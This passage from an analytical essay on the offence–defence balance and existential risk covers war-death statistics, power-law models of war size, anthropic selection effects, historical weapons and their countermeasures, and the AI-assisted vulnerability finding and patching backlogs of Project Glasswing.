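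Tabarrok tentatively suggests that the balance between attack and defence was stable in the past because almost every attacker is also a defender. Invaders have to hold the land they conquer, and hackers have to protect their own systems, so a technology that makes attacking easier also threatens the people who use it. Wei Dai replied in a comment on the essay that somebody who wants to destroy the world with a pathogen has nothing to defend. Another commenter, David Manheim, added that if Tabarrok's explanation is right, people should worry more about bioweapons, because an attacker using them doesn't need a defence.

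### Where the war-death series comes from

The graph is based on the Conflict Catalog, a list of conflicts since 1400 compiled by the political scientist Peter Brecke from many historical studies. It includes political conflicts that killed at least 32 people in a year, and it aims to count both soldiers and civilians, including those who died of hunger and disease. Our World in Data's *Global death rate in violent political conflicts over the long run* (2023) calculates yearly rates by spreading each conflict's deaths evenly over its duration, adding up the deaths for each year and dividing by an estimate of the world's population. Where Brecke found no death toll, it enters 32, the lowest number that qualifies, so a war that killed 32,000 people would be counted as 32 deaths if its toll was missing.

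Brecke calls the catalogue unfinished and says it could easily grow by 20% or more. The gaps are worst for the distant past and for places outside Europe, so the early centuries were probably deadlier than the graph suggests, and a real decline could appear as a flat line. He also warns that his sources differ in how far they include deaths from disease and starvation (quoted in Our World in Data's *Notes on five sources of the world conflict death rate since 1989*, 2018). The current series ends in 2000. Older versions took military deaths after 1946 from a separate dataset, according to text reposted by Brewminate, so the last part of Tabarrok's graph may not be comparable with the rest.

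### What war deaths measure

Even a perfect series of war deaths would be a poor measure of the offence–defence balance, because the balance describes a particular attacker and defender rather than the whole world. Strong defences can make wars longer and deadlier, as in the trenches of the First World War. In Bressler, Trager and Dafoe's model, described earlier, the worst wars occur when neither attacker nor defender has much advantage, so a rise in deaths could mean that attack had become easier or harder. In the comments on Tabarrok's essay, Ben Stewart accepted that shifts in the balance may have little effect on how often or how intensely states fight, but he denied that this shows technology doesn't change the balance. He expected cheap weapons to matter more when terrorists have them.

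Several readers suggested that the death rate depends mainly on how much loss societies will bear before they stop fighting. One thought the limit was around 100 deaths per 100,000 people a year. Such a limit would explain why very different weapons led to similar death rates, but it would make the graph much less reassuring, because it works only if people can stop the killing. A contagious pathogen would keep spreading after its makers gave up.

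The graph also has a logarithmic scale, so every tenfold increase takes up the same height. Business Insider's *This insane chart shows how violence has spiked* gives approximate values of 150 deaths per 100,000 people for the Thirty Years' War, 90 for the First World War and 200 for the Second, but only 2 for the year 2000, about the same as in 1400. The rate can therefore show "almost no trend" and still swing a hundredfold. If it rose from 2 by a factor of 10,000, a fifth of humanity would die in a year. The rate might later return to its old average, but a large enough swing would leave no survivors.

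One critic argued that the worst peaks in war deaths have been getting higher, with no year above 100 deaths per 100,000 people before 1600 and several since. Another reader answered that seventeenth-century wars were just as destructive for the countries involved. The English Civil War may have killed 4.5% of the population, but it barely affected the world total. This reader thought wars have become larger mainly because more of the world fights at the same time. A third reader pointed out that a handful of extreme wars cannot establish a trend, and the critic largely conceded the point. Even if wars are no deadlier for the countries that fight them, a more connected world matters for existential risk because a single war can now reach everybody.

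### Whether large wars have become rarer

The psychologist Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) describes a "long peace" since 1945, in which great powers and developed countries have stopped fighting each other. It is hard to tell whether this reflects a real change or good luck, because a few enormous wars cause most of the deaths. In the Correlates of War dataset, which many studies of war use, the Second World War has 16.6 million battle deaths, while the median war between states has 7,900.

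In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) examined 565 conflicts since the year 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. The death tolls roughly follow a power law, a pattern in which the chance of a war exceeding a given size falls only slowly as the size increases. The chance falls so slowly that the average toll would be infinite if there were no limit on how many people a war could kill. Using the world's population as the limit, they estimated that the true average for large conflicts is about twice the recorded average, because the record is too short to include a representative number of the worst wars.

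Cirillo and Taleb also measured the time between conflicts that killed at least 5 million people, and found an average of 93 years. If such conflicts arrive at random at that rate, there is a 52% chance of going 60 years without one. Scaling past death tolls up to today's population reduces the average to 35 years and the chance of a 60-year gap to 18%. In either case, such a gap is not unusual enough to show that anything has changed, but Cirillo and Taleb say the data do not show that nothing has changed either.

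*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) restates a study Clauset published in 2018. He tested Lewis Fry Richardson's model, in which wars begin at random at a constant rate and their sizes follow an unchanging power law. Clauset kept the starting dates of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, but gave each war a size drawn at random from the historical sizes. He simulated many histories this way and compared them with the real one, looking at the largest quarter of wars, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths.

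| Period | Large wars that began | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

About 62% of the simulated histories had a period at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940, and 11% had a period at least as violent as 1914–1939. Clauset therefore found no need to assume that the underlying danger had changed. If it hasn't, the chance of another war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War is about 43% per century.

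The rate of large wars halved after 1940, but the test cannot distinguish this from luck. Clauset accepts that there may have been a real change, though not a dramatic one. He calculates that the post-war pattern would have to continue for about another hundred years before researchers could confirm a change from the numbers alone. In an interview for Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, he gives a range of 100 to 140 years and says that information about who fights and why might shorten the wait.

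In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller also found no long-term decline in war. According to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019), he calculated that if humanity continues to fight 50 wars a century, each century has a 13% chance of a war whose battle deaths exceed 1% of the world's population. He also gives each war about a 1% chance of being more intense than any international war of the past two centuries. Over 50 wars, that implies a 39% chance of at least one such war, close to Clauset's 43%, though both used the same dataset.

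Reiter (2020), in *Only the Dead and the Future of War*, agreed with Braumoeller about the Cold War but was more hopeful about the period after it. With the arguable exception of the fighting between Russia and Ukraine, states had not gone to war with each other since 2003, the longest such period since before Napoleon. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine ended that period in 2022, which shows that 17 years without a war between states is weak evidence of a lasting change.

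Other statisticians do find a change-point, a date that divides the record into two periods with different patterns. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) lists studies that place one around 1950 or 1965, although one of them also identifies the 1830s, 1910 and 1994 as candidates. The latest work has not settled the matter. *Pi-Change* (2026) analyses combat deaths from 1816 to 2007 with an algorithm that is given 1914 and 1939 as likely change-points, and its results support the long peace. But people picked those dates because they already knew when the world wars began, so the result is weaker evidence than a change predicted beforehand. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) finds a change-point in battle deaths and tries to date it more precisely by counting words such as "anti-war" in books. The word counts help only if attitudes and battle deaths changed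 at the same time, which the paper acknowledges is a strong assumption.

The trend also depends on whether researchers count deaths or the share of people killed. *Is War Less Deadly?*, a teaching text that uses a newer dataset for 1816–2014, finds no trend in total battle deaths per war, but a decline relative to world population, the population of the warring countries and the size of their armies. Clauset objects that dividing by world population nearly always produces a decline because population has grown so fast, and that there is little evidence that wars grow in proportion to population. He is right that such a decline can't show that people have become more peaceful, but the share of humanity killed is the relevant measure for existential risk.

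Better medicine may explain part of the decline. *Is War Less Deadly?* cites the political scientist Tanisha Fazal's finding that armies used to have about three wounded soldiers for every one killed, whereas modern armies have about ten. The share of casualties who die has therefore fallen from about 25% to 9%, so the same amount of fighting kills far fewer soldiers. Medicine has clearly worked as a protective technology here, but it would do little for people in a nuclear war that also destroyed the hospitals.

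In *Fooled by Belligerence*, a reply to a critique by Taleb, Pinker says that the chance of war may have fallen while the damage from the worst imaginable war has increased. He also notes that wars between great powers became steadily more destructive from 1500 to 1945. Besides the number of wars, his evidence for a real change is that countries had cut conscription and military spending relative to their economies, and that developed states no longer seriously planned to fight one another. This evidence is useful, but it is about politics, which can change much faster than a century-long average.

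If Clauset is right, the rate of large wars has stayed roughly constant through two centuries of enormous technological change, which he calls "a profound mystery". This supports Tabarrok's claim that technology hasn't made war much more or less common. But if the rate of large wars stays constant while weapons grow more powerful, the risk of extinction would still rise.

### Why the largest wars matter most

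In Clauset's power law, wars ten times as deadly are about a third as common. Each tenfold step up in size adds about three times as many expected deaths as the step before, so most of the expected harm comes from wars larger than any in the record. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) explains why sizes vary so much. It uses yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008 and finds that fighting tends to grow or shrink by a multiple of its current level. The most common outcome is no change from one year to the next, but a tenfold or hundredfold increase is about as likely as an equally large decrease. Civil wars tend to die down once they become very large, while wars between states remain at risk of escalating further.

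In Clauset's model, a war at least as large as the Second World War happens about once in 161 years. A war with as many deaths as there are people alive today would be almost 500 times as large. Extending the model's power law to that size makes such a war about 27 times as rare, or once in roughly 4,300 years, which is 0.02% a year. This figure is unreliable because the formula describes battle deaths and must fail for large enough wars, since it also predicts wars that kill more people than exist. The largest share of humanity killed in any conflict in Cirillo and Taleb's data is 19%, in third-century China. Some researchers think other curves fit war deaths better than a power law does, and these can give very different estimates for wars larger than any on record.

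### Disasters and air travel

Technology has made some dangers smaller. Natural disasters killed roughly half a million people a year in the 1920s, according to the disaster database EM-DAT, when the world had about 2 billion people. In recent decades, they have killed about 50,000 a year in a population several times as large. The total was about 86,000 in 2023, when a major earthquake struck Turkey and Syria, and about 17,000 in 2024. Shelters and a warning system helped reduce cyclone deaths in Bangladesh. A cyclone killed at least 300,000 people there in 1970, before they were built, and a storm of similar strength killed about 4,000 in 2007.

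Flight safety has improved even more. Arnold Barnett, who studies airline safety at MIT, calculates that a passenger's risk of being killed was about one in 350,000 per flight in 1968–1977, and one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Engineers achieved this partly by investigating each crash and changing aircraft, training and rules to prevent similar crashes.

These defensive successes contradict the idea that technology always makes life more dangerous. But people can't learn from an extinction as airlines learn from crashes, because nobody would be left to investigate it. Accident and disaster statistics are also weak evidence about deliberate attacks, because attackers, unlike storms, look for gaps in a country's defences. The worst aviation accident before 2001 killed 583 people, whereas the hijackers of 11 September killed nearly 3,000 with airliners that were safer than ever in ordinary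 use.

Deaths from ordinary disasters can also fall while a much larger extreme risk remains. Suppose natural disasters kill 50,000 people every year, and each year also carries a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion. The catastrophe adds an expected 8 million deaths a year, 160 times as many as the disasters. Yet there is a 90% chance that a century of records would include no such catastrophe. Better forecasts could then halve the recorded disaster deaths while reducing total expected deaths by only 0.3%.

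### Eighty years without a nuclear catastrophe

A quiet record does put some limit on the danger. To find the highest yearly chance, p, that n quiet years do not rule out at 95% confidence, set the chance of getting through all of them equal to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This shortcut is called the rule of three because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The world has gone about 80 years without a nuclear catastrophe since the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, so the exact formula gives an upper limit of 3.7% on the annual probability of one.

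| Yearly chance of nuclear catastrophe | Chance of 80 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next century |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 45% | 63% |
| 2% | 20% | 87% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 98% |

The record rules out very little. A rate of 1% a year would make a catastrophe in the next century more likely than not, while a rate of 0.1% would make one unlikely, yet the record fits the lower rate only about twice as well. Getting the upper limit down to 0.1% a year would take a record of about 3,000 years without a catastrophe.

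The calculation limits only the sum of the yearly hazard rates since 1945, which has to be below about 3, so the danger could have varied from year to year. Even a decade at 10% a year would use up only about a third of that limit. The record also concerns nuclear catastrophe in general, and many nuclear wars would leave survivors, so it can't show how likely such a war would be to end humanity.

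### Records that only survivors can read

If a nuclear war had killed everyone in 1962, nobody would be alive to estimate the risk today. Gwern, commenting on Tabarrok's essay, pointed out that the graph of war deaths necessarily leaves out full-scale nuclear war for this kind of reason. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named the effect the "anthropic shadow" in 2010 and argued that it leads people to underestimate the risk of catastrophes that would have prevented them from existing. The extreme version of the argument is that survivors always find a record without extinctions, whether the risk was high or low, so they can't learn anything about the risk from it.

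Others, including the philosopher Teruji Thomas, deny that this biases estimates from the historical record. One reason for doubt comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher John Leslie, in which a prisoner faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen and they all miss. The prisoner would not have lived to observe any other result, but would still be right to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. Similarly, humanity is more likely to survive for a long time if the risk is low, so its long survival is evidence of low risk.

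For human-made extinction, the dispute over whether survival counts as evidence makes little difference, because 80 years of survival is weak evidence in any case. Suppose someone thinks yearly extinction risks of 0.1% and 1% are equally likely. Surviving 80 years should raise their confidence in the lower figure from 50% to 67% if survival counts as evidence, and leave it at 50% if it doesn't. They should take the higher figure seriously either way.

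The dispute matters more for natural risks, where the record covers hundreds of thousands of years, although Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think selection bias is probably small even there. Selection bias matters least for disasters that leave many survivors. If a nuclear war killed a tenth of humanity, the other nine tenths could still record it, so selection bias only slightly weakens the evidence from the absence of such a war.

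Selection also distorts the record of catastrophes more than the record of near misses. If humanity had survived a very high risk by luck, its records should usually contain many near misses. These can therefore provide evidence that a count of catastrophes cannot, although historians still have to judge how close each one came to catastrophe.

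## Weapons and defences in military history

Unlike totals of war deaths, the histories of individual weapons can show whether people found a way to counter a weapon and how long it took. Political scientists have also used these histories to test offence–defence theory, which holds that war is more likely when conquest is easy.

### Offence–defence theory and its tests

*The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (Fearon, 1997) traces the modern form of offence-defence theory to a 1978 article by Robert Jervis. Jervis wrote that offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy another state's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. He thought this depends mostly on technology and geography. When attack is easy, a state that waits may lose everything, so even governments that only want to be left alone have reason to arm heavily and strike first.

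In 1998, Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann proposed measuring the balance between attack and defence by how large an advantage in forces or spending an attacker needs to win, assuming both sides use their weapons as well as they can. They applied this measure only to pairs of states and abandoned the idea of a single balance for the whole world, because a weapon that helps an attacker on an open plain may help a defender in the mountains.

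In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, Van Evera (1998) used a much broader definition, which also counts alliances and the popularity of governments. He divided modern European history into periods and judged, for each period, whether conquest was easy and whether leaders thought it was. He then compared these judgements with how much the great powers fought.

| Period | Military factors favoured | All factors together favoured | Leaders thought they favoured | War among great powers |
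|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1792 | Defenders | Neither | Neither | Medium |
| 1792–1815 | Attackers | Attackers | Attackers | High |
| 1816–1856 | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1856–1871 | Neither | Attackers | Attackers | Medium |
| 1871–1890 | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1890–1918 | Defenders | Defenders | Attackers | High |
| 1919–1945 | Attackers | Attackers | Attackers | High |
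| 1945–1990s | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders | Low |

In Europe, the amount of war very closely matched leaders' beliefs about how easy conquest was. It matched the actual ease of conquest less well, mainly because of the First World War, when leaders expected a quick victory although conquest had become extremely hard. Van Evera also looked at ancient China, where mass infantry and better siege engines made conquest easier between 722 and 221 BCE, and wars became more frequent and more brutal. His third case was the United States, which is unusually safe from invasion and has fought other great powers only three times, compared with an average of five for Britain, France, Russia and Germany. He considered the European test fairly strong and the other two weak.

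The entries in the table are Van Evera's own estimates, and he made them knowing when the wars had happened. Fearon, discussing an earlier version of the test, objects that its results depend mostly on alliances. If Britain's willingness to oppose aggressors counts as part of the balance, the theory comes close to the claim that war is less likely when states try to prevent it.

Fearon's own test gave the opposite result, that wars between great powers were rarer when attack was easier. He took long, indecisive wars as a sign that defence was strong, and short, decisive ones as a sign that attack was. Between 1648 and 1789, the median war involving a great power lasted four years, and great powers fought each other about once every seven years. Between 1815 and 1913, the median was less than ten months, and great powers fought each other about once every 25 years.

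His explanation is that rulers fear decisive wars more. Suppose two states value territory by the square root of the share they hold, so that losing the last province hurts more than losing the first. If war brings total victory or total defeat with equal chances, its expected value is 0.5, so each state will accept any peaceful settlement that leaves it at least 25% of the territory. If an even split is a third equally likely outcome, the expected value of war rises to 0.57, and each state will hold out for at least 32%. That leaves fewer settlements that both prefer to fighting. Van Evera accepts the logic but replies that there are very few historical examples of leaders who thought this way.

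Later statistical work has counted against the theory. *Offense-defense theory* (2005) tested it on military disputes between states, and the results cast doubt on it. Nilsson (2012), in *Offense–Defense Balance, War Duration, and the Security Dilemma*, examined wars from 1817 to 1992 and found no support for the idea that wars are shorter when offence has the advantage. This is also a problem for Fearon, who used the length of wars to measure the balance.

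In *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, Lynn-Jones (2001) lists the usual objections to the theory, including that nobody can classify weapons as offensive or defensive and that states misjudge the balance. He finds many of them unpersuasive but thinks scholars should stop looking for a single definition of the balance. Lieber (2000) challenges Van Evera more directly in *Grasping the Technological Peace*, which studies railways, artillery and small arms, tanks, and nuclear weapons. He concludes that technology can occasionally favour offence or defence, but that beliefs about the technological balance have little effect on whether states go to war.

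The political scientist Stephen Biddle argues in *Military Power* (2004) that technology matters less than how armies use it, and that the same technology can have opposite effects under different tactics. For example, Fearon notes that people usually credit tanks with making attack easy in the 1930s, yet analysts thought defenders had the advantage decades later, when NATO and the Warsaw Pact faced each other with tank armies. If Germany alone had worked out how to use tanks by 1940, then Germany had become stronger without attack necessarily becoming easier than defence.

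These disputes are mostly about what causes war. For existential risk, it matters more whether protection against a new weapon arrives and how long it takes.

### Cannon and fortresses

High stone walls protected medieval towns because attackers had to climb them, dig under them or starve out the people inside. By the mid-fifteenth century, heavy cannon could knock these walls down. Ottoman guns breached the walls of Constantinople in 1453. When Charles VIII of France invaded Italy in 1494 with mobile siege guns, some fortresses fell within hours.

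Italian engineers responded with low, thick walls backed by earth, which absorbed cannonballs instead of shattering. They also added angular bastions that stuck out from the walls. Defenders on each bastion could fire along the face of the next, so attackers had nowhere to shelter at the foot of the wall. The design was mature by the 1530s, about forty years after Charles's invasion and eighty after the fall of Constantinople.

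It took much longer to spread and improve. According to Fearon, seventeenth-century fortification, especially the work of Louis XIV's engineer Vauban, more than cancelled out the earlier gains in artillery. An army that bypassed one of these fortresses either exposed its supply lines or seriously weakened itself by leaving troops behind to contain the garrison.

The new walls were extremely expensive. Siena began building them in the 1550s and spent so much that it could not pay for an adequate army. Its enemies attacked before the work was finished, and the city surrendered in 1555. Strong fortresses did not bring peace either, since the frequent wars that Fearon counts between 1648 and 1789 consisted largely of sieges.

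### Machine guns, trenches and tanks

In the First World War, the new technology helped defenders, and attackers had to find ways to counter it. Van Evera attributes the stalemate to a combination of fast-firing guns, barbed wire and trenches, which gave defenders a large advantage wherever the enemy attacked, and railways, which let defenders bring up reinforcements faster than the attackers could. The attackers could not use the same lines because the defenders destroyed track as they retreated and some countries used different gauges.

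Continuous trench lines formed in the autumn of 1914. Britain first used tanks in September 1916, but they were few and unreliable. By the Battle of Amiens in August 1918, the Allies had learned to use tanks, infantry, artillery and aircraft together, a method known as combined arms. Developing it took almost four years, during which millions of people died. Even then, tanks were very vulnerable. Biddle points out in Military Times' *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (2023) that Britain lost 98% of its tanks in four days at Amiens.

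Germany later built its army around fast armoured breakthroughs and defeated France in six weeks in 1940. Defenders countered these breakthroughs with deep belts of mines and anti-tank guns, keeping their own tanks in reserve. The Soviet army used this defence to stop a huge German offensive at Kursk in July 1943, three years after the fall of France.

Van Evera finds only two occasions since 1789 when an unprovoked aggressor overran a great power. The victim was France both times, and it recovered because other countries were still able to fight and helped restore its independence. After a global catastrophe, there would be no outside powers to help with recovery.

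### Nuclear missiles and the missing defence

Fighters and anti-aircraft missiles could shoot down the bombers that carried the first nuclear weapons. But even a good defence would let some bombers through, and one was enough to destroy a city. In 1957, the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile. Such a missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, and its warhead arrives at several kilometres a second.

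Engineers learned to intercept warheads. In 1962, an American Nike Zeus interceptor passed close enough to a dummy warhead that a nuclear explosion would have destroyed it. Stopping a large attack was much harder. In space, a light balloon travels as fast as a heavy warhead, so attackers can hide each warhead among cheap decoys. From 1970, the United States also deployed missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at a different target.

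The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two defended sites each, with up to 100 interceptors per site. They reduced this to one site each in 1974. One reason was cost, and another was that a partial defence can make starting a nuclear war more tempting.

Suppose two rivals have 1,000 warheads each, and one of them builds a defence that can stop 100. If the other side attacks first and launches all its warheads, 900 get through and the defence is almost useless. But if the defended side attacks first and destroys 900 of its rival's warheads on the ground, it can stop all 100 that remain. The defence is therefore most useful if its owner attacks first, which gives the rival reason to build more warheads, or to fire them before it loses them.

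The United States completed its one site, in North Dakota, in 1975 for about $6 billion, and shut it down within months. It left the treaty in 2002 and now has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, intended mainly to stop a small attack by North Korea. The system has succeeded in a little over half of its intercept tests.

If each interceptor has a 55% chance of hitting and they fail independently, firing four at every missile gives a 96% chance of stopping it. But at four per missile, 44 interceptors can engage only 11 missiles, and the chance of stopping all 11 is about 63%. The real chance would be lower if decoys that fooled one interceptor also fooled the other three, as they might. Russia has deployed about 1,700 strategic warheads. In 2025, President Trump announced plans for a much larger system, called Golden Dome, to defend against Russia and China as well.

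Nearly seventy years after the first intercontinental missile, no country can protect its cities from a large nuclear attack. Safety has depended on deterrence, the threat to retaliate. Van Evera explains that this threat is hard to remove because a state would have to destroy almost all of its enemy's weapons at once to attack safely. The enemy only has to keep enough of them to do unacceptable damage in return, which is easy because warheads are small, light and cheap for the damage they do.

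He therefore concludes that nuclear weapons gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. This makes sense in offence–defence theory because a state with a secure nuclear force is almost impossible to conquer, but that doesn't mean its people are protected. Nuclear weapons made conquest harder by making it easy to kill most of the people in a country, and for existential risk the ease of killing matters more than the difficulty of conquest.

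The evidence that deterrence has prevented war is suggestive but limited. The long peace among great powers since 1945 is consistent with deterrence, but Fearon points out that wars between great powers had been getting rarer since 1495, so something else may explain part of the peace. He also says the effect of nuclear weapons depends on how states deploy them. Bombers crowded onto exposed airfields give an enemy reason to strike first, whereas secure forces, such as missiles on hidden submarines, do not. Lieber, in a later book reviewed in Strategic Studies Quarterly's *War and the Engineers*, argues that even nuclear weapons did not change the fundamentals of political competition.

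Deterrence also does not prevent a war that begins with a false alarm. On 9 November 1979, computers at the headquarters of North American air defence showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard. Within minutes, officers checked the radars and satellites directly, found no sign of an attack and called off the alert.

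On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Relations were especially tense because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the report was a false alarm. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not trust the new system. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds, which the system misidentified as missile launches.

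It is hard to judge how close either incident came to nuclear war. Senior leaders would still have had to order a launch, and ground radars would have shown no incoming missiles. But the leaders would have had only minutes to decide, and nobody had foreseen what caused either false alarm.

Governments have since reduced the danger, but nuclear war remains a state risk. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Missile submarines make it less urgent to launch on warning, because they can retaliate after an attack. The number of nuclear warheads worldwide has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000.

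### Drones and the cost of stopping them

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 greatly sped up the contest between weapons and countermeasures. In August 2023, Biddle argued that new technology had changed the results of fighting less than many people believed. He estimated that Ukrainian artillery, often guided by drones, had caused about eight Russian casualties per hundred rounds, compared with three in the Second World War and two in the First. The figure of eight depends on Ukraine's own estimate of Russian losses. Tank losses were also less unusual than they seemed. Russia and Ukraine had each lost more than half of their tanks in a year and a half, but in 1943 Germany lost 113% of the number it had started the year with.

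Biddle's explanation is that armies adapt. Soldiers spread out, take cover and hide, and engineers find ways to interfere with new weapons. In June 2022, the United States gave Ukraine HIMARS rocket launchers, whose rockets use satellite signals to find their targets. By the time Biddle wrote, just over a year later, Russia was routinely jamming those signals.

He wrote this before small explosive drones became widespread. By 2025, most estimates attributed the majority of casualties to drones. Jamming their radio links worked well until both armies began using drones controlled through a long fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot affect. An article in Responsible Statecraft nevertheless concludes that the new weapons have shifted the advantage back towards defenders. Ukrainian anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles helped blunt the first Russian assault, and drones have since inflicted very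 heavy losses on Russian forces trying to advance.

Russia began using the Iranian-designed Shahed, a long-range drone, against cities and power stations in the autumn of 2022. Estimates of its price vary, but about $35,000 is typical. The table compares this with approximate 2025 prices for weapons that can shoot it down.

| Interceptor | Cost per shot | Cost relative to the drone |
|---|---|---|
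| Patriot PAC-3 missile | $4 million | About 115 times |
| Standard Missile-2, used by US warships | $2 million | About 60 times |
| Coyote interceptor | $100,000 | About 3 times |
| Ukrainian interceptor drone | $2,000–5,000 | A seventeenth to a seventh |

A Patriot missile can still be worth firing at a drone that would otherwise destroy a power station. The bigger problem is supply, since manufacturers delivered about 600 PAC-3 missiles in 2025, while Russia launched more than 6,000 long-range drones at Ukraine in July of that year alone. From late 2023, American warships in the Red Sea also used missiles costing about $2 million each to shoot down cheap drones launched by the Houthi movement in Yemen.

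Ukraine began using its own interceptor drones in large numbers in 2025, nearly three years after the first Shahed attacks. If an interceptor costs $5,000 and hits one time in three, destroying a Shahed takes three interceptors on average. They cost $15,000 in total, less than half the price of the Shahed, though this excludes the cost of radars and crews. Russia has responded with faster, jet-powered drones. Cheap interceptors also cannot stop ballistic missiles, so Ukraine still needs Patriots.

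### How often a defence arrived, and how late

Defenders found at least a partial answer to four of the five attacking weapons described here, but not to the only one that could plausibly end civilization.

| Attacking weapon | Answer | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| Siege cannon | Low walls and angled bastions | 40 to 80 years |
| Massed tanks | Mines, anti-tank guns and reserves in depth | 3 years |
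| Satellite-guided rockets | Jamming | About a year |
| Long-range attack drones | Interceptor drones | 3 years |
| Nuclear missiles | None; deterrence instead | Nearly 70 years so far |

If a new weapon could end civilization, the chance of surviving delays like these would depend on how likely someone was to use it before a complete defence was ready. If the yearly risk of use stayed constant, the total risk would grow with the length of the delay.

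| Yearly risk | Catastrophe within 3 years | Within 40 years | Within 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 4% | 8% |
| 1% | 3% | 33% | 55% |
| 10% | 27% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Civilization would usually survive a three-year delay, even at fairly high risk, but it would survive a delay as long as the one after siege cannon only if people almost never tried to use the weapon. Military history may also make short delays look easier to achieve than they would be, because past defenders could learn from repeated attacks, which would be impossible with a weapon that could end civilization. The Soviet army learned to stop massed tanks by losing battles to them, and Ukraine developed interceptor drones under constant attack.

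Deterrence is the more useful precedent in this respect, because the superpowers developed it without fighting a nuclear war against each other. But it works only against attackers who can be identified and who care about surviving, so it would not stop Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

The success rate of four out of five is unreliable because the cases are famous and were chosen after their outcomes were known. The same problem affects offence–defence theory. Fearon complains that scholars used the First World War both to develop the theory and to test it, so the war would be expected to fit. The measured delays also depend partly on when counting starts. Europeans had cannon by the 1320s, so counting from then would make the delay about two centuries.

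The selection of cases could bias the result in either direction. Weapons that defenders countered immediately tend to be forgotten, which makes defence look slower than it usually is. But the histories above mostly follow countries that survived long enough to adapt. At Omdurman in 1898, a British-led army with machine guns and modern artillery killed at least 10,000 Sudanese soldiers and lost about 50 of its own. The Sudanese state collapsed within about a year, while European armies had twenty more years to learn how to attack machine guns. In Van Evera's Chinese case, the number of independent states fell from two hundred to one as conquest became easier. A fairer count would start with a list of new weapons chosen without regard to what happened next, and include the societies that never found a way to counter them.

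## Software security as a measured contest

Software security, unlike military history, has something close to a list of weapons drawn up before the outcomes were known. A reported flaw in a program usually gets an entry in a public catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), in most cases before anyone has seen an attack that uses it. Security companies keep separate lists of the flaws that attackers have used. Comparing these lists with the catalogue shows what share of known flaws led to attacks, and how soon. The catalogue grows by tens of thousands of entries a year, so trends can appear within months.

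Attackers and defenders also use largely the same tools, because a program that searches code for flaws works for whoever runs it. The contest therefore resembles Garfinkel and Dafoe's ten-flaw model, in which more searching by both sides first helps attackers and later helps defenders. The main gap in the record is attacks that victims never notice.

### From finding a flaw to fixing it

Before users are safe from a flaw, somebody has to find it, check that it is real and report it to the program's maintainers. The maintainers write a correction, called a patch, and users install it. By convention, finders publish the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The delay gives users time to install the patch before most attackers learn of the flaw.

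An attacker who finds a software flaw before defenders do can use it against everybody until a patch comes out. The patch protects people who install it, but it also helps other attackers locate the flaw, which increases the danger to anyone who hasn't installed it.

Defenders have more steps than attackers, so faster searching alone shortens their total time by a smaller proportion. Suppose each side needs 60 days to find a flaw, after which defenders need 60 days to write a patch and another 60 to get it installed, while attackers need a week to prepare an attack. If new tools halve the search time for both, the defenders' total falls from 180 days to 150, and the attackers' falls from 67 to 37.

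### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The most detailed figures on these steps come from Project Glasswing, which the AI company Anthropic launched in April 2026. It gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had not released to the public because safeguards against misuse were not strong enough. Within about a month, Anthropic and these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic also searched over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain.

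Anthropic publishes running totals for the open-source projects. Coopersmith (2026) quoted the May totals in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November totals.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
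| Reported but apparently not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate of patching, clearing the backlog would take almost four years, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

The table somewhat overstates the problem. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and some reports were very recent. Anthropic also sent maintainers 3,225 findings without an outside check, so some may not be real flaws. But several maintainers told Anthropic they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. Anthropic has since said it will steadily shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

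Companies that repair their own code can patch flaws faster because they don't have to wait for volunteers. Anthropic's business customers used another of its models to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

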